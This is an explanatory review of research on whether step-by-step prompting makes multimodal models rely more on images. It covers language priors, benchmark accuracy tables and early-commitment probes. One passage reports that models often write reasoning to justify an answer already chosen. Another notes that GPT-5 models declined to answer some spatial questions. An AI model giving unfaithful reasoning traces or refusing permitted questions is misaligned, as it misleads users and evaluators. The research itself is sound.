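# Step-by-step prompting as a remedy for perception shortcuts in multimodal models

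## Perception shortcuts and the step-by-step prompt

A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images. A user can give it a photograph, a chart or an X-ray and ask a question about it, and the model answers in words. Researchers call this task visual question answering. The answers are often right, but a right answer does not establish that the model used the picture. For example, "yellow" is usually the right answer to "What color is the banana?", so a model can often answer correctly without the picture.

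A model takes a perception shortcut when it reaches an answer without using the visual evidence that settles the question. One simple remedy is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user tells the model to write out its reasoning before answering. The prompt is meant to make the model describe the relevant part of the picture first and then answer from that part, but the model may not do so.

### From image to answer

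Most multimodal models have an image encoder, a language model and a connector between the two. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple example, the open model LLaVA-1.5. Its encoder divides the image into small patches and turns them into vectors. The connector, a two-layer network, maps those vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. The resulting vectors, called visual tokens, represent the image in the sequence that the language model processes. That sequence also contains the tokens of the question, which are words or pieces of words.

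From there on, the model works like an ordinary language model. One pass through the network gives a probability for every possible next token; the software picks one, appends it and runs the network again. In direct answering, the model is prompted for the answer alone, so the first pass produces the answer's first token. If the answer is "yellow" or "C", that token is more or less the whole answer. The network does a lot of computation across its layers during that pass, but the model writes no intermediate step that a later pass could use or a person could read.

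*See, Think, Use* (2026) splits a correct answer into three stages: the model must see the evidence, think about it correctly, and use it when it answers. A shortcut can therefore occur even when the visual tokens contain everything necessary. Visual grounding, in what follows, means the dependence of an answer or a reasoning step on what the image shows. (Confusingly, it is also the name of a benchmark task, finding a described object in a picture. That task goes by "object localization" here.)

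### Where the shortcuts come from

The oldest worry is that models rely on language priors, which are expectations about the answer based on the question's wording and general knowledge, regardless of what the image shows. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) counted answers in VQA, then a widely used dataset. "Tennis" was right for 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those that began "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a", without reading the rest or looking at the image, would have been right 87% of the time. Part of the cause was that the question writers could see the image, and people rarely ask about something, such as a clock tower, that isn't there.

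They had crowd workers find, for each question, a second, similar image with a different answer. The two images form a counterfactual image pair, meaning that they differ in the evidence for the question, so a grounded answer should change. A model that answers from the wording alone gives the same answer for both images and must get one wrong. Three leading models trained on the old data scored 6 to 7 points lower on the new data. A model that never received the image dropped by about as much, from 48.2% to 41.4%, which suggests that the models with images had been relying on much the same regularities. Workers found no suitable partner image for 22% of the questions, including the one about the banana. A year later, *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) described models that still overwhelmingly answered "2" to "how many" and "white" to "what color", and introduced test sets in which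 the common answers differ from those in training.

Better models still have this problem, and in one respect they make it worse because they guess better. *Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang et al., 2026) gave strong models the questions and answer options from video benchmarks but withheld the videos. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 58.2% on VideoMME, where chance is 25%. One example question asks in which direction a person pours cooking oil, and the options are the sink, the floor, the counter and the wok. The paper's main claim, that 40–60% of the questions are answerable from text alone, includes lucky guesses. If Gemini answered some questions from the text and guessed evenly among four options on the rest, it answered about 44% from the text, which is still a large share. This does not show that the same model ignores the video when it has one.

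Answer format is another source of shortcuts. Some models habitually pick a certain option letter or number, which can coincide with the answer key. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) presents *BedBench*, a set of tasks about computer-generated block objects. With the images removed, all three models in one test answered "3" to every question about the number of visible floors and scored 43%. The researchers also built a five-option version of a block-counting task in which the right answer was always third. Gemma4-31B, an open model, chose the third option every time without images and scored 100%. Format habits can also come from training. The original LLaVA tended to say "yes" to yes/no questions, which Liu and colleagues attributed to a lack of such questions in its training data.

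Some shortcuts do use the image. The model relies on a coarse visual cue that often accompanies the right answer and misses the detail that decides it. *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (2025) notes that deep networks in general tend to rely on cues that are easy to find but have no causal bearing on the answer, and gives the example of medical-imaging models that exploit confounding artifacts in the scans. In *Beyond Perceptual Shortcuts*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a clear example using videos of colliding shapes. The questions are hypothetical, such as which objects would collide if the yellow ball were absent. Often the ball makes no difference, so a model can match the options against the collisions in the original video and skip the hypothetical. This was possible for 74% of the training questions they classified. They use "perceptual shortcut" only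 for shortcuts within the visual input, while here the term also covers language priors and format habits. The distinction matters for testing because removing the image exposes a model that guesses from the words, but not one that depends on the wrong part of the image. The second model will also do badly without the image, and so will look grounded.

*Evidence-RL* (2026) similarly lists language priors, dataset shortcuts and irrelevant visual context as sources that compete with image evidence. These sources overlap (a standing preference for "yes" comes partly from priors and partly from format), but a remedy may work on one without affecting the others.

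### Two prompts

*Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical images, used the two prompts below on the same models and questions. The notation for the outputs follows *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), where M is the model, a is the answer and r is the reasoning trace, the text the model writes before its final answer.

| | Direct answering | Chain-of-thought prompting |
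|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." | "Please reason step by step", with the final answer in a box |
| Output | a = M(image, direct prompt, question) | (r, a) = M(image, reasoning prompt, question) |
| Text before the answer | none | the reasoning trace r |
| Input to the first answer token | image, prompt, question | image, prompt, question and r |

Liu and colleagues introduced the direct prompt for LLaVA-1.5 because models trained on short-answer datasets had trouble with the length of their replies. InstructBLIP, an earlier model, answered "yes" to "Is this unusual? Please explain in detail." They added the prompt, which requests a single-word answer, to the short-answer questions in training, and the model learned to change the length of its replies on request. For multiple-choice questions they used a variant that requests the option's letter.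 On MME, a benchmark of yes/no perception questions, the formatting prompt raised the score from 1197 to about 1324 with the same training datasets. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes pairing each instruction with output in the desired form, short or long, as a regular part of instruction tuning, the stage at which a model learns to follow written instructions. So for many models the direct prompt is not a neutral baseline, because it requests a format they were heavily trained to produce.

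Jin and colleagues give an example using a geometry problem in which four angles of x/6, x/4, x/3 and x/2 lie along a straight line in a figure that is not to scale. Qwen2.5-VL-72B picks 168 when prompted for the answer alone. When prompted to reason, it reads the four angles off the figure, sets their sum to 180 degrees and gets the correct answer, 144.

*From Perception to Reasoning* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multimodal chain of thought, formalizes the basic text version of step-by-step answering as a chain in which each step depends on the input and the previous step, and the answer y depends only on the last step, P(y | rₙ). This is an idealization, because in an actual model the visual tokens and the question are still in the sequence when the model generates the answer. The relevant probability is therefore P(a | image, prompt, question, r). The prompt does not force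 the answer to depend on the written reasoning, so both information from the image and a language prior can affect the answer either through that reasoning or directly.

### The case for reasoning first

Zhu and colleagues argue in general terms that direct answers rely on statistical patterns from training, which leads to skipped steps and misattributions, and that explicit steps should help.

A longer trace gives the model more computation before it has to answer, because each written token is another pass through the network, and the visual tokens remain available throughout. The trace also gives the model an occasion to name its evidence. A model asked only for a number can answer "3" out of habit, while a list of objects has to contain particular objects. Finally, a person can check a trace. In another example from Jin and colleagues, the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B has to count the items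 in a picture. It lists seven of them by color and type and answers 7, but the right answer is 9. A reader can compare the list with the picture to find what is missing, which a bare "7" does not allow.

Step-by-step prompting began with text-only models. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put a few worked solutions into the prompt and found large gains on math word problems. They also ran two controls relevant to the arguments above. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, which added tokens but no content. In the other, it wrote the reasoning after the answer. Both performed about as well as the ordinary prompt. On those problems, at least, extra tokens alone were not enough, and the model had to write out the steps in words before answering. The researchers left open how fully the written steps reflect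 the computation behind an answer.

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) then dropped the worked examples and added only "Let's think step by step". A second prompt extracted the final answer from the resulting text. Accuracy on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, rose from 17.7% to 78.7%.

These early papers give reasons for caution about using step-by-step prompts on images. Wei and colleagues found little or no gain, and sometimes a loss, on problems that take a single step. Kojima and colleagues found no gain on commonsense questions, and on one set of them accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. Many questions about images take one step (what color is the shirt, is there a dog), and many rely on common sense. Kojima and colleagues also found that on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, changing the answer-extraction phrase raised the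 score for direct answering from 12.7% to 54.3%, with no reasoning involved. A difference in scores between two prompts can therefore come from format as easily as from reasoning.

Work on images followed within the year. *Learn to Explain* (2022) introduced ScienceQA, a set of about 21,000 multiple-choice science questions, many with pictures. Writing out an explanation improved GPT-3, a text-only model, by 1.2% and a fine-tuned text model by 4%. Supplying the explanations in the input improved GPT-3 by 19%, although a supplied explanation may well give the answer away. In *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a system that generates a rationale from both the text and the picture, then infers the answer with that rationale as additional input. With under a billion parameters, it set a record on ScienceQA, and they reported that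 it reduced hallucination, meaning statements that the input does not support. The models in both papers are now tiny or obsolete, but generating a rationale before the answer is still the basic design.

The analogy with text is weaker than it looks. The evidence in a word problem is already in words and reasoning only has to rearrange it, but to answer a question about a picture, the model must first extract the evidence from the visual tokens. In the standard design, the encoder runs once, before the model writes anything, so reasoning can change how the language model interprets those tokens but cannot add detail to them.

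### Prompted and trained reasoning

Models that reason step by step can be instruction-tuned or reasoning-trained. An instruction-tuned model has learned to follow instructions but has had no special training to reason at length, so it produces a reasoning trace because the prompt asks for one. A reasoning-trained model has learned, usually by reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct final answers), to write long reasoning before it answers. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) associates reasoning-trained models with self-reflection and verification, whereas earlier prompts produced plain step-by-step explanations. It also mentions early doubts about how much reasoning-trained models gain over direct answering in some settings.

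With an instruction-tuned model, an experimenter can keep the weights fixed and change only the prompt, as Jin and colleagues did with 14 models, including GPT-4.1 and the Qwen2.5-VL family. They compared each reasoning-trained model, such as QVQ-72B-Preview, with the model it was trained from, so any difference reflects both the extra training and the longer reasoning trace. Some newer models let experimenters turn thinking on or off without changing the weights, though the BedBench experiments also changed the prompt when they turned thinking on. Results from one of these designs may not hold for another.

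Evidence is still needed on whether step-by-step prompting raises accuracy, whether the reasoning changes the answer, and whether the answer depends more on the image. Accuracy results vary a good deal by task, and a higher score could come from better elimination among the options as much as from better use of the image. A model may also favour its final answer before or just after the reasoning begins, which is called early commitment. The trace then mostly justifies a choice the model would have made anyway. If step-by-step prompting does make the answer depend more on the image, replacing the image with its counterfactual partner should change the answer more often with the prompt than without it.

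## Accuracy with and without step-by-step prompting

Whether step-by-step prompting raises accuracy depends mainly on the kind of question. In the broadest comparison, Jin and colleagues tested 14 instruction-tuned models on 12 tasks, six they class as perception and six as reasoning. Each model answered the same questions with a direct prompt and with a reasoning prompt. The table shows the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, when the models reasoned first.

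| Task | Test sets | Questions | Change with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MathVerse | 200 | +6.1 |
| Questions about several images | MUIRBench | 200 | +4.9 |
| Science | MMMU | 200 | +2.9 |
| Logic puzzles | PuzzleVQA | 200 | +1.9 |
| Hallucination | HallusionBench, POPE | 500 | +1.1 |
| Reading text in images | TextVQA, OCRBench | 400 | +0.8 |
| Spatial questions | SpatialEval | 200 | +0.6 |
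| Mixed general tests | MME, MMStar, MMT-Bench | 600 | +0.5 |
| Algorithm puzzles | AlgoPuzzleVQA | 200 | +0.2 |
| Knowledge questions | A-OKVQA | 200 | −3.3 |
| Object localization | RefCOCO, RefCOCOg | 300 | −4.6 |
| Counting | Super-CLEVR | 200 | −4.8 |

Several of these changes are too small to mean much. On a 200-question test, one question is worth half a point, so accuracy on the algorithm puzzles rose by less than one question per model. Jin and colleagues also ran each test only once. If exactly one of the two prompts gives the right answer on 40 of the 200 questions, chance alone can shift the measured change for a single model by about six points in either direction. Averaging over models reduces this noise but doesn't remove it, because all the models answered the same questions. The changes at the top and bottom of the table are probably real, and those in the middle are best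 read as no change.

Step-by-step prompting improves accuracy on tasks where much of the reasoning can be done in words. Jin and colleagues argue that math and science problems mostly need textual reasoning once the model has a basic reading of the figure. With several images, the models tend to describe each one and then compare the descriptions. To measure the visual difficulty, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini write visual and textual sub-questions for the math and logic problems. For one geometry problem, the visual sub-question asks how two triangles in the figure are related (they are similar), and the textual one asks for y in (12 − 8)/y = y/8. Models scored about 20 points lower on the visual sub-questions. Across models, overall math scores correlated more strongly with visual scores (0.84) than with textual scores (0.70), though both correlations are high, as one would expect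 if good models are good at most things. Step-by-step prompting seems to help most with textual reasoning, which models already handle better than the visual part.

Counting and localization require little reasoning once the model has perceived the image. Jin and colleagues suggest that the extra steps are unnecessary for these tasks and may distract the model. In the earlier counting example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B listed only seven of the nine items and so reached the wrong total, but it answered correctly when asked directly. The loss on knowledge questions is consistent with an earlier text-only study by Kojima and colleagues, which found that step-by-step prompting did not help with commonsense questions.

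Part of the drop in localization accuracy may come from the prompt format. The task calls for the coordinates of a box around the object and has no answer options, but both localization prompts, as printed in the appendix, also ask for an option letter. A model that writes a paragraph before answering has more opportunity to be confused by these instructions.

### Where model size matters

Average changes in accuracy were small on logic and algorithm puzzles, but larger models tended to gain from reasoning while smaller ones gained little or lost accuracy. The tasks include finding the missing number in a patterned figure and solving the eight queens problem on a chessboard. Each step of the model's reasoning builds on what it has read from the picture, so an early misreading can make all the later steps wrong. Jin and colleagues attributed over 80% of the errors they analyzed on logic puzzles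 to faulty reasoning about visual information.

Even large models can do worse with step-by-step prompting. In one example, GPT-4o has to find the missing number in a hexagon and picks the correct answer, 3, when asked directly. When prompted to reason step by step, it tries sums of opposite numbers, then averages, and gets 6, which is not among the options. It finally answers 8, citing "some additional checks" that it never describes.

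*You Only Think Once* (2026) reports a similar effect of model size in a newer family, Qwen3.5, on MathVision, a set of competition math problems with figures. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, scored 14.0% with thinking and 15.3% with direct answering. The 2-billion-parameter model also did worse with thinking, at about 40% against 44%, but the 4-billion-parameter model did better with it, at about 68% against 66%. One reason is that the two smaller models often didn't finish their reasoning, so they got no credit for the problem. Over six benchmarks, the smallest model averaged 37.3% with thinking and 38.3% without.

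A small model can lose accuracy because it reasons poorly or because it reaches its token limit, and an accuracy figure alone doesn't show which happened.

### Spatial questions and the word "consistently"

The strongest claim against step-by-step prompting concerns spatial questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 13 multiple-choice benchmarks, covering skills such as judging left and right, depth, relative size and changes of viewpoint. They conclude that step-by-step prompting "consistently degrades performance". Their main example is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which averages 62.68% with a plain prompt and 59.68% when told to write out its thinking.

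Accuracy falls on 11 of the 13 benchmarks, all except 3DSRBench and MMSIBench. The largest drop, from 83.8% to 76.1%, is on CV-Bench3D, which asks about depth and distance. The average loss of 3 points counts every benchmark equally, although 3DSRBench has about 5,200 questions and the smallest benchmark has 150. Weighting by the number of questions reduces the loss to about 1.8 points.

Kancheti and colleagues tested eight general open models, including one reasoning-trained model, and all eight score lower with the reasoning prompt. They put the average drop at 3%, but the eight differences in their chart average 2.3 points. Two of the models provide very little evidence about the prompt's effect, because a model that can't do a task has little accuracy to lose. LLaVA-v1.6-7B averages 38.3% with the plain prompt, slightly below the 38.8% expected from random guessing. InternVL3-8B gets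 about half the questions right on VSR and MMVP, which is no better than random guessing. Without these two models, the average drop is 2.7 points.

More than half of the largest drop, 4.5 points for InternVL3.5-38B, comes from two benchmarks. On one, MMSIBench, the score falls from 30.6% to 12.7%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Many responses probably ended without a usable answer, which would be a failure for users but not evidence of worse spatial judgment.

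Unlike on the logic puzzles, larger models don't prevent the loss of accuracy here. The 3-, 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL lose 2.6, 3.0 and 2.6 points. This is a good argument against expecting a bigger model to fix the problem.

The reasoning prompt has no clear or consistent effect on the accuracy of the proprietary GPT models. Three of the five do slightly better with it: GPT-4o by 0.50 points, GPT-4.1-mini by 0.39 and GPT-5-mini by 0.08. GPT-5 loses 0.65 points and GPT-5-nano loses 1.23. Most of GPT-5's loss comes from a 7-point drop on one benchmark, MindCube, which tests reasoning across viewpoints. GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano also sometimes declined to answer on two benchmarks under the reasoning prompt. The researchers left those refusals out of the scores, and counting them as wrong would make the losses larger.

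Kancheti and colleagues suspect that these models avoid losing accuracy because their reasoning is short. On one question, GPT-5-mini wrote about 350 characters, while Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking wrote about 3,600 and reconsidered twice. Both answered correctly. This is a reasonable guess, but the models differ in far more than response length.

Jin and colleagues' change of +0.6 on spatial questions also appears to conflict with Kancheti and colleagues' results. But the two groups used very different pictures. Jin and colleagues' example from SpatialEval is a simple map with named shops, and the model has to count the objects northwest of one of them. Once it has the positions, it can work through the names one by one. Kancheti and colleagues chose benchmarks with real objects in natural scenes, where judging the position is most of the task. Both kinds of task are called "spatial reasoning", so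 the label is a poor guide to when the prompt will help.

### Reasoning-trained models and their base models

Kancheti and colleagues were well placed to test whether training a model to reason fixes what a prompt alone does badly, because eight of their models started from the same base, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table gives average accuracy over the 13 benchmarks, using each trained model's own reasoning prompt.

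| Model | Reasoning prompt | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (the base) | 59.68 | 62.68 |
| Vision-G1 | 63.26 | 62.85 |
| ThinkLite | 62.61 | 62.74 |
| GThinker | 62.52 | 39.38 |
| TreeVGR | 61.11 | 62.60 |
| VL-Rethinker | 60.99 | 62.18 |
| ViGoRL | 60.68 | 62.52 |
| Vision-R1 | 58.86 | 59.60 |
| R1-Onevision | 46.88 | 47.84 |

With their reasoning prompts, seven of the eight models score below the base model's 62.68, though ThinkLite and GThinker are less than 0.2 points behind, which is effectively a tie. Only Vision-G1 scores higher, by 0.6 points. It also scored highest of the eight when the researchers replaced the images with plain gray, so part of its lead may come from the wording of the questions.

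This comparison changes both the training and the prompt. When the base model is also prompted to reason step by step, it scores 59.68, and six of the eight trained models beat it. With the plain prompt, five of the eight score within half a point of the base model. For most of these models, then, training seems to have recovered much of the accuracy lost to written reasoning, but added little to the base model's accuracy when it answers directly. R1-Onevision, however, does badly with both prompts.

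GThinker's score fell 23 points with the plain prompt because of a formatting failure, so the drop is not evidence that reasoning helps. Without its usual instructions, the model often produced a stray tool-call marker followed by blank lines until it hit the length limit. The wording of the reasoning prompt also matters. GThinker scored 62.52 with the prompt from its training and 59.57 with a generic one, a gap about as large as the whole effect of reasoning on the base model.

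Jin and colleagues compared six reasoning-trained models with their base models across all 12 tasks in the study. The five open models changed by between −2.3 and +1.6 points, with an average of −0.4. Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking scored 6.3 points higher than Gemini-2.0-Flash overall. It gained 24.7 points on algorithm puzzles and 18.0 on mathematics, but lost 8.3 on spatial questions.

They suggest that the open models gained little because their developers trained them mainly on math problems. That can't be the whole explanation, because ViGoRL and TreeVGR were trained specifically for spatial reasoning and still finished 2.0 and 1.6 points below their base model in the tests by Kancheti and colleagues. TreeVGR improved on some benchmarks, such as MindCube (35.1% to 44.3%), but dropped from 85.4% to 74.8% on VSR, which tests simple relations between objects. Training for one kind of spatial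 question may reduce accuracy on another.

### Does a "direct" prompt stop the reasoning?

All of these comparisons assume that the model doesn't reason in the direct condition. This assumption is fairly safe for the instruction-tuned models that Jin and colleagues tested, because they told the models to answer immediately. Kancheti and colleagues' plain prompt was less strict. They told the model that it was a spatial-reasoning assistant and asked it to select an option, but they didn't forbid an explanation.

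The assumption is even weaker for reasoning-trained models. GThinker started malformed reasoning even without the instruction to reason. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which was trained to think before answering, differed in accuracy by only 0.64 points between the prompts, as expected if it reasons under both. The GPT-5 models by default reason in hidden text before they reply, and omitting "think first" from the system prompt doesn't switch this off. The small differences in their scores may therefore come from comparing hidden reasoning alone with hidden reasoning plus a visible summary.

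The label "direct answer" can be misleading, because a model may still write a long response in that condition. In *You Only Think Once*, the smallest Qwen3.5 model generated about 7,000 tokens per problem in the "direct answer" condition, compared with 17,300 when thinking.

Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, used a stricter method with open models. In the direct condition, he appended the start of an answer, "Answer: (", and compared the probabilities the model gave to the two option letters, so the model could not write anything first. In the reasoning condition, he let it write up to 512 tokens after "Let's think step by step" and then read off the answer the same way. This method also avoids most problems with answer formats and unfinished replies.

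On 2,850 two-option spatial questions, six of eight open models scored significantly lower with step-by-step prompting, by 1.4 to 9.2 points. Molmo-7B-D lost 1.7 points, which was not statistically significant, and InternVL3.5-8B gained 2.5. The result depends heavily on the questions. Without one set of computer-drawn overlapping shapes, there are three significant losses and one gain. On 767 separate questions from two existing benchmarks, the changes ranged from −3.1 to +1.3 points, and none was statistically significant.

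That near-zero average combines losses on some questions with gains on others. Reasoning lowered the models' accuracy by 7.2 points on relative depth questions in BLINK but raised it by 8.6 points on height questions in 3DSRBench. On the 3DSRBench questions where accuracy improved, direct answers had been worse than chance, so something was steering the models toward the wrong option, and writing out reasoning weakened that effect. This may also be why 3DSRBench was an exception for Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the other study.

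### Newer models

Jin and colleagues' task-by-task figures cover models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-VL. Kancheti and colleagues' figures extend to GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL, both from 2025. All of these models are well behind the best ones available in late 2026.

The BedBench paper, *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?*, compared thinking and non-thinking modes on 12 open models, including the Qwen3.5 and Gemma4 families. Thinking added about 14 points on counting the distinct colors on a block object and deciding whether the object fits in a container. Both tasks break down into steps that a model can write out, such as listing colors or comparing dimensions. Thinking lowered accuracy on estimating the total number of blocks. Accuracy on reporting the exact number of blocks of each color was very low in both modes, at 0.7% without thinking and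 1.0% with it.

Giving Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B larger token budgets for thinking did not help much either. Average accuracy on distinct colors rose from 49.0% to 59.2% at 2,048 tokens and then leveled off. On total blocks, it fell from 37.4% with no thinking to 19.8% at 4,096 tokens. The researchers read 44 reasoning traces that ended in wrong answers and found a misreading of the image in 42. They tested GPT-5, Gemini-3.1-Pro and the other proprietary models only with thinking on, so there are no results without thinking to compare for those models.

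Zhang compared direct and step-by-step prompting on six proprietary models from late 2026, using 576 hard questions about which of two overlapping shapes is in front. For direct prompting, he set reasoning to its lowest level or turned it off.

| Model | Direct | With reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-4-Argon | 96.7 | 96.9 | +0.2 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 91.3 | 93.2 | +1.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.2 | 84.7 | −0.5 |
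| Qwen3.8-Max | 77.4 | 78.8 | +1.4 |
| HY4 | 69.2 | 70.9 | +1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 61.0 | 59.4 | −1.6 |

None of these models shows the large losses of the open ones. GPT-6-Astra has the clearest gain, with 14 questions going from wrong to right and 3 from right to wrong. But the lowest reasoning setting does not necessarily turn reasoning off. In another of Zhang's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 used 196 hidden reasoning tokens before giving a one-letter answer. The results are good evidence that step-by-step prompting doesn't inevitably harm spatial judgment, but they cover only one narrow kind of question about drawn shapes, so they don't show whether the losses on counting, localization or knowledge questions persist in current models.

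### Why accuracy cannot show grounding

Even a clear gain in accuracy would not show that the model used the image more. Suppose a model can answer a share k of the questions correctly and guesses evenly among m options on the rest. Its expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/m, which is 55% if k is 40% and each question has four options. If step-by-step reasoning then lets it rule out two wrong options on each remaining question from their wording alone, its expected accuracy rises to 70% without any new evidence from the images.

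Models may also guess some answers more often than others. On BedBench, always giving the most common answer to each task would average 36.7%, while the best model, Gemini-3-Flash, reached 51.5%. Changing the question format can produce a large apparent improvement. On the block-counting task, the open models scored an average of 39 points higher when the third option was always correct than on the open-ended version with the same images.

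Accuracy can stay about the same even when many answers change. In Zhang's test, reasoning raised HY4's score by only 1.8 points, but 68 answers went from wrong to right and 58 from right to wrong, together more than a fifth of the questions. The score alone doesn't show whether the new right answers depend on the image any more than the old ones did.

A fall in accuracy is also ambiguous. In one set of Zhang's drawings of overlapping shapes, the shape in front was always the larger one, so a model could succeed by picking the larger shape without checking which one covers the other. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 84.0% on this set when answering directly and 58.2% with reasoning. When Zhang balanced the drawings so that neither size nor height on the page revealed the answer, the same model scored 52.4% directly and 53.0% with reasoning, both close to chance. The model had hardly been using the overlap,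 and most of the accuracy it lost with reasoning on the first set had come from a shortcut.

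## Whether the reasoning changes the answer or justifies it

A model given a step-by-step prompt may end with the answer it would have given anyway. To test this, researchers cut the reasoning trace off after step t, append a phrase such as "Therefore the answer is", and record the probability of each possible answer. Repeating this at every step shows when the final answer became the most probable. At step 0 there is no reasoning yet, so the probe gives something close to the direct answer. If the final answer is the most probable at step 0 and at every later step, the trace mostly justified an existing choice. If the most probable answer changes between steps, the reasoning affected the answer, though not necessarily for the better.

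The probe forces the model to guess when it would normally have kept writing, and a forced guess is weaker evidence of commitment than an answer the model gives unprompted.

### Early confidence in the correct answer

Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2026) applied the probe to six open models in *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used ChartQA (questions about charts), CLEVR (computer-drawn scenes of simple objects) and CV-Bench (general perception). They first compared the two prompts on two of the models.

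| Model and dataset | Direct | With reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ChartQA | 83.44 | 79.23 | −4.21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CLEVR | 86.25 | 85.71 | −0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CV-Bench | 70.75 | 66.96 | −3.79 |
| InternVL3.5-4B, ChartQA | 86.25 | 82.33 | −3.92 |
| InternVL3.5-4B, CLEVR | 65.50 | 65.17 | −0.33 |
| InternVL3.5-4B, CV-Bench | 61.82 | 59.82 | −2.00 |

Reasoning lowers accuracy in all six comparisons. The ChartQA losses are clear, at about 60 of 1,500 questions for each model. The CLEVR losses are about 11 and 7 of 2,000 questions, which is too few to mean much.

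To look for a cause, the researchers measured the model's confidence in the correct answer y*, which has K tokens, after t tokens of reasoning:

ℓₜ(y*) = (1/K) Σₖ p(y*ₖ | image, question, r₁…rₜ, probe phrase, earlier answer tokens)

Their early-commitment score averages this over the whole trace, relative to the confidence in a meaningless padding token:

EC-AUC = (1/T) Σₜ [log ℓₜ(y*) − log ℓₜ(padding)]

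A high score means the model favored the correct answer from early on. Sinha and colleagues also used two measures of how much the model relies on the image. The answer-think ratio is the answer tokens' total attention to the visual tokens divided by the trace tokens' total attention to them. The visual-dependence score is the average fall in log ℓₜ(y*) when a blank image replaces the original and the trace stays the same. The table gives the results for ChartQA.

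| Model | Accuracy with reasoning | Early commitment | Answer-think ratio | Visual dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 78.44 | 0.939 | 0.875 | 0.06 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 82.23 | 0.893 | 0.709 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 74.56 | 0.858 | 0.714 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.23 | 0.765 | 0.793 | 0.97 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 83.43 | 0.238 | 0.661 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 78.45 | 0.412 | 0.674 | 0.84 |

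In each family, the smaller model commits to an answer earlier and depends less on the image. Sinha and colleagues infer that models often write their reasoning to fit an answer they have already chosen.

The early-commitment score tracks the correct answer, not the answer the model ends up giving, so a high score isn't enough to show that the reasoning only justifies an answer the model had already chosen. A model that can read "42" off a chart in a single pass should be confident at once, and a high score then only means that the question was easy. Early commitment to a wrong answer, which is the harmful kind, lowers the score. The scale is also hard to interpret. InternVL3.5-4B scores 0.971 on CV-Bench, although it gets only about 60% of the questions right with either prompt, so the score can't be an average probability of the correct answer.

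The two image measures also have problems. The answer-think ratio compares totals, so a longer trace lowers it even if no token attends more to the image. With natural logarithms, a visual-dependence score of 0.97 means that the correct answer is typically about 2.6 times as probable with the real chart as with a blank one, and a score of 0.06 means 1.06 times. But the formula uses reference traces that GPT-5-mini wrote with access to the correct answer. Once such a trace states the height of the relevant bar, a model can finish the problem without the chart, so a low score can mean that the trace already states the visual evidence.

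### Training a model to commit later

If early commitment causes errors, delaying it should raise accuracy. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a fine-tuning method called Attentive-CoT. Standard fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce reference traces and answers, with a loss L_SFT. Attentive-CoT adds a delay penalty and an attention penalty:

L = L_SFT + mean over t of log(1 + πₜ/π_ans) − mean over t of log Aₜ

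Here πₜ is the probability that the next token at position t of the trace is the first token of the correct answer, and π_ans is the same probability at the point where the answer belongs. Aₜ is the average share of attention on the visual tokens. The delay penalty shrinks when the answer is much more probable at the end than during the trace. The researchers apply the penalty only to the first half of the trace.

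The probe phrase is absent from πₜ, so the delay penalty discourages the model from writing the answer early. A model could in principle avoid the penalty by writing the answer later without deciding on it any later. However, the probe scores also fell. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ChartQA, early commitment was 0.572 after standard fine-tuning and 0.315 after Attentive-CoT, while accuracy barely changed, from 86.61% to 86.82%.

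Across the six models, Attentive-CoT beat standard fine-tuning by an average of 1.0 points on ChartQA, 3.8 on CLEVR and 2.6 on CV-Bench. InternVL3.5-8B did slightly worse with Attentive-CoT on ChartQA (90.85% against 91.07%). On CLEVR, the same model scored 83.70% with Attentive-CoT, below its 86.67% before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning only on final answers beat Attentive-CoT on ChartQA for every model, by 0.3 to 3.1 points. On CLEVR, Attentive-CoT beat answer-only fine-tuning for five of the six models, by up to 1.6 points.

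An ablation on Qwen2.5-VL-3B helps separate the effects of the two penalties. On CLEVR, the delay penalty alone cut early commitment from 0.897 to 0.686 but added only 0.5 points of accuracy. The attention penalty alone added 1.4 points, and the two together added 2.3. Later commitment alone therefore seems to improve accuracy very little.

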